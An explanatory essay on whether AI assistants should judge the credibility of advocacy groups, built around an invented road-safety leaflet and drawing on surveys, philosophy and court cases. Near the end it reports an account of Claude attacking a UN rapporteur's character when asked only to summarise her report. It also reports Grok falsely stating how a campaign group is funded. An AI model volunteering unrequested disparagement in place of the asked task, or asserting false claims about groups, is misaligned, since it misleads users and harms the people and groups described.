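# Should AI assistants judge the credibility of advocacy groups and political messaging?

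## What it means for an assistant to judge credibility

AI assistants are conversational products, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language, often after searching the web. People sometimes ask them about the source of a political claim more than the claim itself, such as whether a campaign group deserves trust, who is behind a leaflet, or whether a meme is misleading. Many of these sources are advocacy groups, meaning organisations that exist to promote a cause or policy, whatever their legal form or funding. Political messaging is the leaflets, advertisements, posts, slogans and memes that these groups, parties and candidates put out to influence political opinion or votes. People disagree about whether an assistant should judge any of this, partly because "credibility" can mean several different things.

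In an invented example, a group named Parents for Safe Streets circulates a leaflet claiming that crashes fell 40% after a bypass opened. The leaflet doesn't mention that a road-building firm funds the group. Suppose the town had 50 crashes a year before the bypass, then 44, 30, 45 and 41 in the next four years. The 40% figure is correct for the second year, which had the fewest crashes, but the four-year average is 40 crashes a year, a fall of 20%.

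The crash records support the claim, but the group's credibility is a separate question. Credibility is how far a source's statements deserve belief because of who makes them, and it matters most for statements that nobody has checked yet, such as those in the next Parents for Safe Streets leaflet. The group's political leaning is a poor guide to both its credibility and the truth of its claims, since a taxpayers' group on the right and a cyclists' group on the left can both keep accurate figures. The merit of the cause is also separate. The bypass may well have been a good idea, since a 20% fall in crashes is substantial, and a town could reasonably build another one while thinking the leaflet misleading.

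Even with truth, leaning and cause set aside, "credible" can mean several things for an advocacy group. It can mean accurate, which is naturally measured by the share of a source's past checkable statements that proved true. Parents for Safe Streets might do very well on this measure. It can also mean open about sponsors, and here the group does badly. Real groups have hidden their sponsors too. In 1993 Philip Morris and other tobacco interests created the National Smokers Alliance, which campaigned as a movement of ordinary smokers. Disguised partisan sites, which look like independent local news but belong to a political network, fail in the same way. Sponsored groups answer that all organising costs money and that their members' worries are real. That is sometimes true, so hidden funding alone does not show that a group's statements are false. Finally, "credible" can mean fair in selecting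 facts. A group that always prints the best year will give readers the wrong idea of what bypasses do, even if every number it prints is true.

There is no obvious way to combine these three qualities into one score. Suppose a rater gives Parents for Safe Streets 95 out of 100 for accuracy, 10 for openness and 30 for selection. With equal weights, the overall score is 45. If accuracy counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, it is 80. Two raters could therefore agree on every fact about the group but disagree about whether it is credible, because they weight the qualities differently.

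### Five forms of judgement

An assistant can pass judgement on the group in more and less explicit ways. In rising order:

1. It can choose which sources to use, for instance by answering a question about the bypass from the council's crash records and leaving the leaflet out.
2. It can state facts about the group, such as who funds it.
3. It can report other people's ratings, such as a low mark from a charity monitor.
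4. It can give a verdict in words: "not a reliable source on road safety".
5. It can give a score, such as the 45 above.

In this report, a verdict is an overall judgement of a source's credibility, in words or as a score. Further along the list, the assistant does more of the weighing for the user, which makes the result harder to check. Anyone can look up a funder, for example, but a user can't check a score of 45 without knowing the weights behind it. The lower forms can still mislead, though. An answer that names the road-building firm but omits that the 40% figure is correct will push most people toward distrust about as firmly as a verdict would.

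It also matters whether the user asked for a verdict. A user who asks "Can I trust Parents for Safe Streets?" is requesting one. If the user asks "Did the bypass cut crashes?" and the assistant answers with a remark about industry propaganda, it is volunteering a verdict. There is decent evidence that people ask chatbots to judge credibility, at least about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which surveyed 45 markets, found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess the reliability of a news source. That use ranked especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. The survey did not ask about advocacy groups.

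Most political questions don't ask an assistant to judge credibility. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, a category that includes fact-checking, while 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued. The conversations are not a random sample (some come from a site for comparing models, others from links that users chose to share), so the exact shares deserve little weight. But if the pattern is roughly right, an assistant has far more occasions to volunteer a judgement in passing than to give one on request.

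Search engines add to those occasions because many now place an AI-written summary above the results, whether or not the user wants one. Eddy (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that six in ten say they read them. Someone who searches for Parents for Safe Streets may get an AI's characterisation of the group without opening an assistant.

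### Where a judgement comes from

An assistant can produce a credibility rating for Parents for Safe Streets even if nobody at an AI company has entered one. The judgement builds up in stages.

An assistant's judgment of a group's credibility starts with the text used to train its model. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) across an enormous collection of web pages and other writing, and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. If the pages that mention a group mostly describe it as an industry front, the model becomes likely to continue the group's name with that description. There may be no pages about a small local group, in which case the model can draw only on the group's name and its resemblance to other groups, and a name like "Parents for Safe Streets" suggests worried parents.

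Training text is not politically balanced, at least where outsiders can inspect it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The sorting was imperfect, but in validation it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so missed right-leaning documents probably don't explain the gap.

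The same team then had the models respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools and compared the models' stances with those in the data. The correlation across eight policy issues was 0.88, which is high but rests on only eight points and does not prove that the data caused the stances. The study also did not test how the models rate advocacy groups or news outlets, and a stance on migration is not the same as a judgement of a migration charity. A partisan skew is a difference in average ratings between left-leaning and right-leaning sources, whatever its cause. Partisan bias is the part of that skew that real differences between the sources do not explain. A lopsided training corpus is a reason to check ratings for bias, but it does not show that they are biased.

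The next stage is training on preferences. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then pairs of answers in which people, or another model working from written principles, have marked one as better. Training makes the preferred answer more likely. The assistant will therefore tend to call a group unreliable outright if the raters like firm answers, and to hedge if they like caution. For Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues found less political material at this stage than in pre-training but a wider imbalance, about 6.3 to one in the example answers and 4.5 to one in the preference pairs. But in most of the models, stances already matched the data before this stage, which suggests that preference training mostly preserves an existing lean.

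The company then adds instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and these can include rules for political answers. A single line can make the model decline to give a verdict it would otherwise have given, or the reverse, without retraining.

The last step is retrieval, which probably matters more than everything before it when the group is obscure. The model writes one or more search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system feeds some of their text to the model, which writes an answer citing a few of the pages. The answer may mention the road-building firm's donations if the list includes an article about them, but it will probably repeat the 40% figure if the only result is the group's own website.

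Retrieval also makes the first form of judgement, choosing sources, unavoidable. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured what share of the pages returned by a search were cited in the answer. In real use, the share ranged from 1.7% to 34.0%, depending on the platform, so even the platform with the highest share left about two thirds of the pages uncited. Some uncited pages may have shaped the answer, but the user can't see that. The cited pages also came from higher-ranked websites than the returned pages did. The study uses high rank as a sign of authority, but its ranking, Tranco, is based on popularity, which is a doubtful guide to honesty when the question is about a parents' group in one town.

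*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared AI search with traditional search and found that 37% of the domains in AI results were absent from the traditional results. The sites AI search favoured were less popular on average than those favoured by traditional search. This does not contradict the other study, which compared cited pages with returned pages rather than one type of search engine with another. The sites AI search favoured also had tidier page structure and easier text. Parents for Safe Streets could therefore gain or lose a place in an answer because of how the headings on its website are laid out.

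Even an assistant told never to comment on any group's credibility has to choose which pages to answer from. Picking them at random would still be a choice, and a bad one, because it would give the leaflet the same standing as the crash records. A company can decide whether its assistant goes any further up the list.

### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

Using assistants is now common in the United States, but using them for politics is much less common. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots, the surveys' usual word for assistants. In the same survey, 42% of all adults said they search for information with chatbots, according to the label on Pew Research Center's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A photo caption in McQue's *AI chatbots are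 becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a story for the broadcaster NPR, wrongly gives 42% as the share of chatbot users who do so. That share is 86%, which is consistent with the chart because 86% of 49% is 42%.

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reported that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that a smaller share, 8% of adults in mid-October, used them for information about the midterm elections. Of that 8%, 71% had used a chatbot to check something they had heard or read elsewhere about candidates or issues, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to the local outlet FingerLakes1.com in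 *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Those two figures are based on 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

That works out to about 6% of adults checking election claims with an assistant. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults, put the figure at 24% for fact-checking something seen online or heard from someone. The Verasight item was not limited to election claims, which helps explain the gap and makes the lower number the safer one for campaign material. Neither survey counted questions about advocacy groups.

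The surveys differ more on trust. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August, found that 7% put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government and 71% put little or none, the worst result of the 15 sources listed. In Britain, Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 63% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, a higher share than for newspapers and television, though only 15.6% trusted them very much. Some of the difference may be national, but much of it is probably due to the sample. The British respondents came from Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to take studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. People who use chatbots are more likely to trust them. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, 44% of chatbot users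 trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else.

People can have little trust in AI assistants and still see their judgements often. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check news about the midterms, 4% named a chatbot and 37% named an internet search, but a search now often opens with an AI summary. The people most likely to see an assistant's judgement of a group like Parents for Safe Streets may be people who would say they never consult an assistant.

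There are three positions in the debate over what the assistant should do. The first is that it should give verdicts, so that a parent who asks about the leaflet learns how credible the group behind it is. The second is that it should answer questions about crashes and bypasses but not judge whether the group is trustworthy. The third is that it should report the evidence and leave the verdict to the reader. In this case, the evidence is the funder, all four years of crash counts and any ratings by others.

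## The case for giving verdicts

Readers can't check most of the political claims they meet, so they have to decide whom to believe. A source's record is good evidence for that decision, but almost nobody has time to compile one. An assistant could do it quickly, and if enough people saw the results, groups would have more reason to be honest. Most of the evidence on this argument concerns experts and politicians, with very little on advocacy groups or news outlets.

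### Choosing whom to believe

To check the Parents for Safe Streets leaflet, a parent would have to find the council's crash records, pick out the right stretch of road and average the figures over several years. She might do that once, but she won't do it for every claim about rents or hospital waiting times in an election campaign. Checking some of those claims would also take training she doesn't have.

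Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this problem its best-known form in philosophy. A novice faces two apparent experts who contradict each other, on a subject where she has no opinions of her own that she trusts. The philosopher John Hardwig had earlier described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better, and he listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

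1. the arguments the experts make for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. what third parties think of the experts, including the bodies that award credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records of accuracy.

An assistant that can search the web can set out both sides' arguments and point to objections that one side never answered. Goldman counted an unanswered objection as modest evidence against the expertise of the side that failed to answer it, even for a novice who can't judge the objection itself, though he warned that quick and polished replies prove little. The assistant can also easily look up third-party ratings where they exist, but few raters cover a parents' group in one town.

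Interests are often easier to find. Goldman cited a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to sponsor work on their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knows who paid should discount a favourable conclusion somewhat. With advocacy groups, however, an assistant can only find sponsors that somebody has disclosed or exposed.

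Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice can't grade an expert's answers when they are given, but many answers become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice who sees the same person repeatedly get such questions right can infer expertise without learning any astronomy. But Goldman conceded that novices rarely have these records available, and a juror can't leave the courtroom to compile one. He ended by asking what kinds of intermediary could help, and supporters of verdicts would suggest AI assistants.

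Supporters of verdicts also argue for giving more than a list of evidence. A parent with all five kinds of evidence would still have to weigh them, and doing that well takes some of the expertise she lacks. If the assistant is better at this than she is, leaving the weighing to her makes the answer worse.

### How much a record is worth

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, then learns that it comes from a group that is three times as likely to assert a claim of this kind when it is true as when it is false. Out of 100 such claims, 50 are true and 50 false, and the group might assert 30 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Since 30 of the 40 claims it asserts are true, her belief should rise to 75%. Her odds have tripled from 1:1 to 3:1, and this multiplier is called the likelihood ratio.

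Another group asserts whatever suits its cause. It would assert 30 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, so its likelihood ratio is one and her belief should stay at 50%. Its assertions give her no information, whereas a reliable liar's would. A group's ratio can also differ by subject, which is a reason to keep records by topic. Given who funds it, Parents for Safe Streets might be well worth hearing on school crossings but uninformative on bypasses.

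The same arithmetic shows that a raw track record can mislead. If 90% of a group's statements prove true, but an informed reader would have given each of them a 90% chance anyway, the group's word has added no information. A group that is right 60% of the time about claims that looked only 20% likely has raised the odds of those claims sixfold. A good verdict would therefore consider how surprising the claims were as well as how many proved true.

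The source of agreement also matters. If a second group with a ratio of three independently confirms the claim, the odds rise to nine to one, or 90%. If the second group merely reprints the first group's press release, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, belief should stay at 75%. Goldman called such a source a "non-discriminating reflector" and concluded that novices often can't go by the number of experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this conclusion is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right, five campaign leaflets with one origin are usually much weaker evidence than five separate investigations, and assistants can do the tedious work of tracing the leaflets to that origin.

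### Compiling records cheaply

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) contains a detailed plan for producing records of this kind. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the idea "reliability tracking" and imagines it as a browser widget that rates public figures and organisations, with health warnings for the unreliable ones. An assistant could draw on the same records when a user asks about a group. The software would work in four steps:

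1. It compiles a database of the source's past public statements.
2. It samples specific claims, notes their dates and sorts them into types such as facts, predictions and promises.
3. A language model scores each claim. It compares facts with primary sources and predictions with what later happened, and it checks whether the source kept its promises on time.
4. It combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim. Readers can open the rating to see how the software reached it, and change the method if they disagree.

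If Parents for Safe Streets said "crashes fell 40%", that would count as a fact, "a second bypass will halve them again" as a prediction and "we will publish our accounts every spring" as a promise. The software might also report patterns by topic, for example that a source is reliable on one subject but keeps overpromising on another.

Forethought estimates that scoring one claim might take thousands of tokens, and that a meaningful record needs hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. Assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on depth. Few people would spend $200 to check a leaflet, but if 20,000 people use the result, the cost is a cent each. These estimates are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to undermine the argument for well-known groups.

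Deciding what counts as true is probably a bigger problem than cost. Many political claims are vague, and Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible interpretation and take a weighted average. Where people dispute the facts themselves, it suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the claim as controversial. If users choose their own sources, two neighbours could see opposite ratings of the same group, and a group has little reason to fear a bad rating that its own supporters will never see. Marking claims as controversial avoids this but leaves gaps in the record, probably on the subjects where people most want help.

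The evidence from prototypes is encouraging but thin. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, of the organisation Sage, tried to automate part of an Arb Research study that graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The original study took about eight person-weeks. Spicer gave one newspaper article by Asimov to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run, while o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions that human readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the humans had on a three-point scale.

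Some of the mismatch may not be error. Spicer suspected that the model had merged two of the missing predictions with similar ones and left out the other two because he had asked only for predictions about technology. Human graders would also differ on some scores, and current models would very likely do better. But the test used a single article full of fairly explicit predictions, and it didn't include collecting the texts, which had taken five of the original eight person-weeks. A campaign group's leaflets and deleted posts would be harder to collect than Asimov's journalism, and its predictions would be harder to pin down.

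### Whether records would make groups more honest

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people say, rather than from better-informed readers. It contrasts two stable states of a society. In a "high-honesty equilibrium", most public statements are honest, so a suspected lie stands out and somebody finds it worth investigating, which keeps honesty the best policy. In a "low-honesty equilibrium", lying is unremarkable and carries little penalty, so people keep lying. Public records that are easy to produce make it more likely that liars will face a penalty, and could help push a society from the second state towards the first.

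There is some experimental evidence that published fact-checks lead politicians to make fewer incorrect statements. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) reports an experiment, run with the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica, that followed 55 mid-rank members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the researchers randomly chose one member who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that member's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a check of it on the Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. The politicians it checked then made fewer incorrect statements than the others, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, for up to eight weeks. Pagella Politica checked only ten politicians, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the researchers found similar responses in a pilot study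 and in observational data.

Mattozzi and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that each further exposure harms a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. If so, a cumulative record should deter politicians more than scattered fact-checks do, because it keeps earlier falsehoods in view, but their experiment didn't test that. Mattozzi and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent legislators in nine US states letters about the risks of being caught lying. News outlets questioned the accuracy of the recipients' statements less often, but the letters had no statistically significant effect on how often fact-checkers did.

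I expect advocacy groups to have a weaker incentive to be accurate than politicians, who can lose their seats and careers. A group depends on donors and members, who may not care much about an exaggerated statistic if they like the cause, and a group with a ruined reputation can reopen under another name. But a group that wants journalists or officials to quote its research has a reputation to protect.

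### The risk of lawsuits

A company whose assistant calls a group unreliable might have to defend the statement in court. On 23 September 2025, Campact, a German campaign organisation, won a preliminary injunction against xAI from the Hamburg Regional Court. The injunction bars xAI from repeating a claim its assistant, Grok, made on X that taxpayers fund Campact. Private donations fund the group, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported.

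*Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that xAI had the burden of proving the statement true and submitted nothing to do so. The court held that AI authorship made no difference to the outcome, and that users may even give such a statement more authority because Grok presents its answers as factual. It also held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it on Grok's account. The order was provisional, and only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent.

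A Munich court reached a similar result in May 2026 over the AI summaries in Google's search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes how the summaries used information about unrelated businesses to link publishing companies to subscription traps. The court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*.

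Forethought suggests that a rating service could protect itself by using a highly transparent method and stating clearly that it only reports what the method produces. Judging by the German rulings, this would probably not excuse a false factual claim. It might better protect the verdict itself, because courts generally allow more room for opinions than for factual claims, especially when the opinions are based on true grounds that readers can see. A file of checked statements would also have given xAI something to submit. But a database of thousands of graded statements will contain mistakes, and any of them could lead to a complaint.

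None of this gives a company much reason to have its assistant withhold only credibility verdicts. Grok's error was a factual claim about who funds a group, and an assistant that never gives verdicts can make the same error.

### What records leave out

The Italian experiment also supports an objection to the whole scheme, which is that keeping records gives groups a reason to say little. Politicians who were fact-checked made fewer claims overall, and a larger share of those claims were impossible to verify. They did not make more correct statements. A group that followed their example would replace "crashes fell 40%" with "our roads are safer", which is too vague to grade.

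Forethought's remedy is to track other measures alongside accuracy, such as who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones that now look wrong. A rater could also publish the share of a group's statements that are too vague to check, and give little credit for statements that everyone already believed, as the likelihood ratio does. These measures would penalize vagueness, although a rater has to decide what counts as interesting. Even without them, readers benefit if groups make fewer false statements and no fewer correct ones.

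Selective use of facts is harder to deal with. Parents for Safe Streets could print the best year in every leaflet and keep a perfect track record. A rater could score what readers will take a statement to mean, using Forethought's weighted average. Suppose 30% of readers take the 40% figure to describe one year, which is true, and 70% take it to describe a lasting fall, which is false because the four-year average fell by only 20%. The claim then scores 0.3. But a rater who thinks the proportions are reversed will score it 0.7, and the group will argue for that score.

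Where the full data are public, a better reply is to look for a pattern. The leaflet used the largest of four yearly falls, which a group picking a year at random would do one time in four. If five leaflets on five different roads each used the best of four years, the odds of that by chance would be about one in a thousand. An assistant could run this check on every number a group prints, which no ordinary reader will do. The check wouldn't catch a group that leaves out a whole subject, such as the effect of the bypass on traffic elsewhere, because there is no obvious list of everything a leaflet should mention.

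New groups have no track record, and small ones have very little. Forethought estimates that a meaningful record needs at least hundreds of claims, while a local group may have published a dozen. Goldman offers a partial solution. If experts with proven records train others, a novice can reasonably infer that the trainees have some of the same expertise. Similarly, an assistant could look at the earlier work of a new group's staff and at the researchers whose figures the group uses. A road-safety group founded by statisticians with good records deserves some trust from the start.

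That helps well-connected newcomers more than it helps a few worried parents, and a sponsor can hire someone respected. For everyone else, the assistant should say that there is no record, which gives the reader no reason to change their view. Some readers will still take this as a warning, which favors established groups. An assistant that followed this rule would also be least useful on the groups readers are least likely to know, including many of those behind local leaflets.

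## The case for declining to give verdicts

An assistant that declines to give verdicts can still give the parent the crash counts and, if she asks, the name of the group's funder. Defenders of this policy can argue that assistants make mistakes, that readers should judge for themselves, that the same mistakes would reach many readers, and that little-known groups would suffer most from them. Almost none of the evidence comes from verdicts on advocacy groups or news outlets. The formal results are about hiring, and the best-known recent case involves a United Nations official.

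### Fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against suppressing opinions. People who suppress an opinion are sure it is false, but people who were sure have often been wrong. They also decide the question for everyone else and, in Mill's words, "exclude every other person from the means of judging". He concluded that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". Mill thought suppression harmful even when the opinion is false, partly because people who never hear a true belief challenged forget the reasons for it.

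A low rating doesn't silence Parents for Safe Streets in the ordinary sense, since the group can still print leaflets. Mill also anticipated the complaint that everyone has to act on judgements that might be wrong. He answered that presuming an opinion true because people have had every chance to refute it and haven't is very different from presuming it true to prevent its refutation. His argument therefore seems to allow a verdict that comes with reasons and can be disputed in public by the group.

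Some uses of a low rating come close to silencing a group. If the assistant leaves a low-rated group's website out of its answers, users may never learn that the group had a reply. Mill also thought that social stigma could suppress opinions as effectively as the law, and a bad rating could make a group lose donors or speaking invitations.

A low rating also makes it harder for the group to dispute the rating. If an assistant wrongly says that crashes never fell 40%, the group can point to the crash records. But if the assistant wrongly calls the group unreliable, readers will discount the group's denial. A reader who should triple her odds that a claim is true when the group asserts it will now leave them unchanged, so the group can win her back only with evidence she can check without trusting it, such as documents. The problem is worse for claims that rest on testimony, such as a tenants'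 group's account of what a landlord told its members.

The risk of error alone can't justify declining to give verdicts. Assistants also get crash figures wrong, and hardly anyone wants them to stop answering questions about crashes. This argument works only if errors about sources are worse than errors about claims. In one respect they are, because a wrong figure misleads a reader about one number, while a wrong verdict on a group affects how she reads every later leaflet from it. But a correct verdict helps her with every later leaflet too, so the argument depends on how often verdicts are right and how easily a group can get a wrong one corrected.

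### Autonomy

Even accurate verdicts might be objectionable if they replace readers' own thinking. Philosophers call interfering with someone's inquiry for her own good "epistemic paternalism". Goldman argued in a 1991 paper that it is sometimes justified. One of his examples was the rules of evidence in court, which allow a judge to keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury because jurors would probably give them too much weight.

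Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended a similar view in his book *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). On his account, an act is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

1. It interferes with someone's freedom to inquire in whatever way she sees fit.
2. Whoever interferes does not consult her.
3. The aim is to leave her with better beliefs or a better understanding.

A verdict that the parent requested does not meet the second condition, and probably not the first, because she chose to inquire by asking an adviser. Refusing her may be more paternalistic than answering. If the company refuses because it thinks she would be better off weighing the evidence herself, it is overriding her choice for her own good, whereas a company that refuses because it fears a lawsuit is protecting itself. Defenders of refusal can reply that withholding a service isn't interference, since she can ask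 a different assistant. That reply is fair as long as some other assistant would answer.

Volunteered verdicts are harder to defend than requested ones, because the user did not ask for help in deciding whom to believe. Users also don't ask for an AI summary to omit an advocacy group's page, and they can't object to an omission they don't know about. Ahlstrom-Vij defended paternalism only where the evidence makes it very likely that everyone affected will end up better informed. Volunteered verdicts on advocacy groups don't currently meet that standard, because there is so little evidence about their accuracy.

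Respecting autonomy can't mean leaving people's beliefs unchanged, however. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that an AI trained to have no effect on beliefs would lie to stop people from changing their minds. If the parent thinks the bypass permanently cut crashes by 40%, any honest answer about the later years should change her mind. A more workable rule is for the assistant to answer the question she asked. This would exclude most volunteered verdicts and allow requested ones.

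One argument for declining is that citizens have a duty to judge political sources for themselves and shouldn't delegate that judgment, even willingly. But voters already take cues from parties, unions, churches and friends, and many would know less without them. The argument would be stronger if relying on assistants made people worse at judging sources, which experiments could test.

### Shared errors

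If voters all consulted one model instead of taking cues from many different people, they would tend to make the same mistakes rather than different ones.

Suppose five local newspapers each assess whether Parents for Safe Streets is reliable, and each gets this kind of question wrong 20% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three err. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. The chance of four is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64%, and the chance of five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The total is about 5.8%. If all five newspapers instead rely on one model that errs 20% of the time, they all make the same errors, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

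| | Five independent reviewers | Five reviewers using one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of reviewers who are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the majority is wrong | 5.8% | 20% |
| Chance that all five are wrong | 0.03% | 20% |

No newspaper has become less accurate, but the town is worse informed. An honest group that one independent newspaper misjudges will almost always find another that judges it correctly, whereas a group that the shared model misjudges is misjudged by all five. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because newspapers that copy one model never disagree. When most of the five independent newspapers are wrong, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one dissents, which gives readers a reason to look again.

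In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a more surprising form of this problem. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy fields planted with a single crop. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

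Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it. The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If that firm switches to its evaluator, it does no worse. If the rival then switches too, the firm does better, because the rival's ranking is now less accurate and more often leaves the best candidate available. Both firms are therefore better off with evaluators. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but both still do worse than if they both used evaluators.

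This result depends on competition, because only one firm can hire a given candidate. But any number of readers can believe the same group. The theorem might apply to two foundations that each want to fund a different road-safety group, but the newspaper arithmetic is the better guide for ordinary readers.

Even in hiring, the damage is limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalised the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm chooses its advice selfishly and none would gain by switching, the total expected value of the hires is at least half of the best achievable. They call this reassuring, though losing half would still be a large loss. The guarantee also requires, roughly, that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without a limit on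 how far advice can violate this condition, the possible loss is unbounded.

Supporters of verdicts can reply that a shared model may be much more accurate than any one newspaper. In the example, a model that erred 5% of the time would be wrong less often than the majority of five independent newspapers. Real newspapers aren't fully independent either. If the five all repeated the same article half the time, and judged independently otherwise, their majority would be wrong about 13% of the time. There is no good estimate of assistants' error rate on advocacy groups, so it's hard to say whether they would beat the newspapers in either case. Several competing assistants would help, but less than their number suggests if they learned from much the same web pages. I think the arithmetic is a good reason for readers to consult more than one kind of source, and a weaker reason for a company to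 withhold verdicts altogether.

### Little-known groups

A model can also be accurate on average but usually wrong about one kind of group. Small, new, foreign and dissenting groups are the most likely to be misjudged, because the model has little information about them and much of it may come from their opponents.

When residents organise against a second bypass, the road-building firm might publish an article calling them "anti-growth activists". One hostile article would hardly matter for a national charity with 1,000 pages written about it, but if the residents have only three pages, including their own website, the firm's article is a third of everything the model can find. The assistant may then repeat the firm's phrase as a neutral description without mentioning its source. For a group abroad, the most informative coverage may also be in a language that is scarce in the training data.

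The way AI companies collect text gives this some weak support. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, an article by the co-head of the advocacy group Free Press, describes a consultancy's study of more than 150 websites. About half of the highly factual sites were open to AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect pages for training), compared with about 90% of the least factual ones. If the only careful report on the residents appeared in a newspaper that blocks crawlers, a model might be trained on worse sources about them. The study also lists a bias towards English and well-resourced publishers. But it measured what crawlers may collect, which can differ a lot from what models are trained on. The article concludes that training favours right-leaning sources, while Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in the training data they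 sampled. Neither study tested models' output about little-known groups.

Declining to judge a residents' group wouldn't put it on equal terms with a national charity that has a familiar name and a professional website. An accurate verdict could help an obscure group with a good record most. An assistant could also say that it has found too little to judge, but it would have to recognize that three pages are thin evidence, and a model can easily write a fluent paragraph from them.

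Critics of Claude have recently described a case of this kind, though it involves a well-known person with powerful opponents. John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat, asked Claude to summarise a report by Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, who is under US sanctions. According to Cook (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel*, Claude attacked Albanese's character instead of summarising the report. Menadue wrote about the case in November 2026 in *Pearls and Irritations*, the policy journal he founded.

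The report, *Truth under the Rubble*, is about the media and the war in Gaza. According to Klein's *The Destruction of Truth* (2026), its central finding was that destroying truth has become integral to destroying a people. Its critics include HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, whose *Francesca Albanese Media Report* (2026) calls it "a regurgitation of activist propaganda". A summary could reasonably mention the dispute in a sentence. But if Menadue's account is right, he got the opponents' view of the author, which he hadn't asked for, before he got the report's contents.

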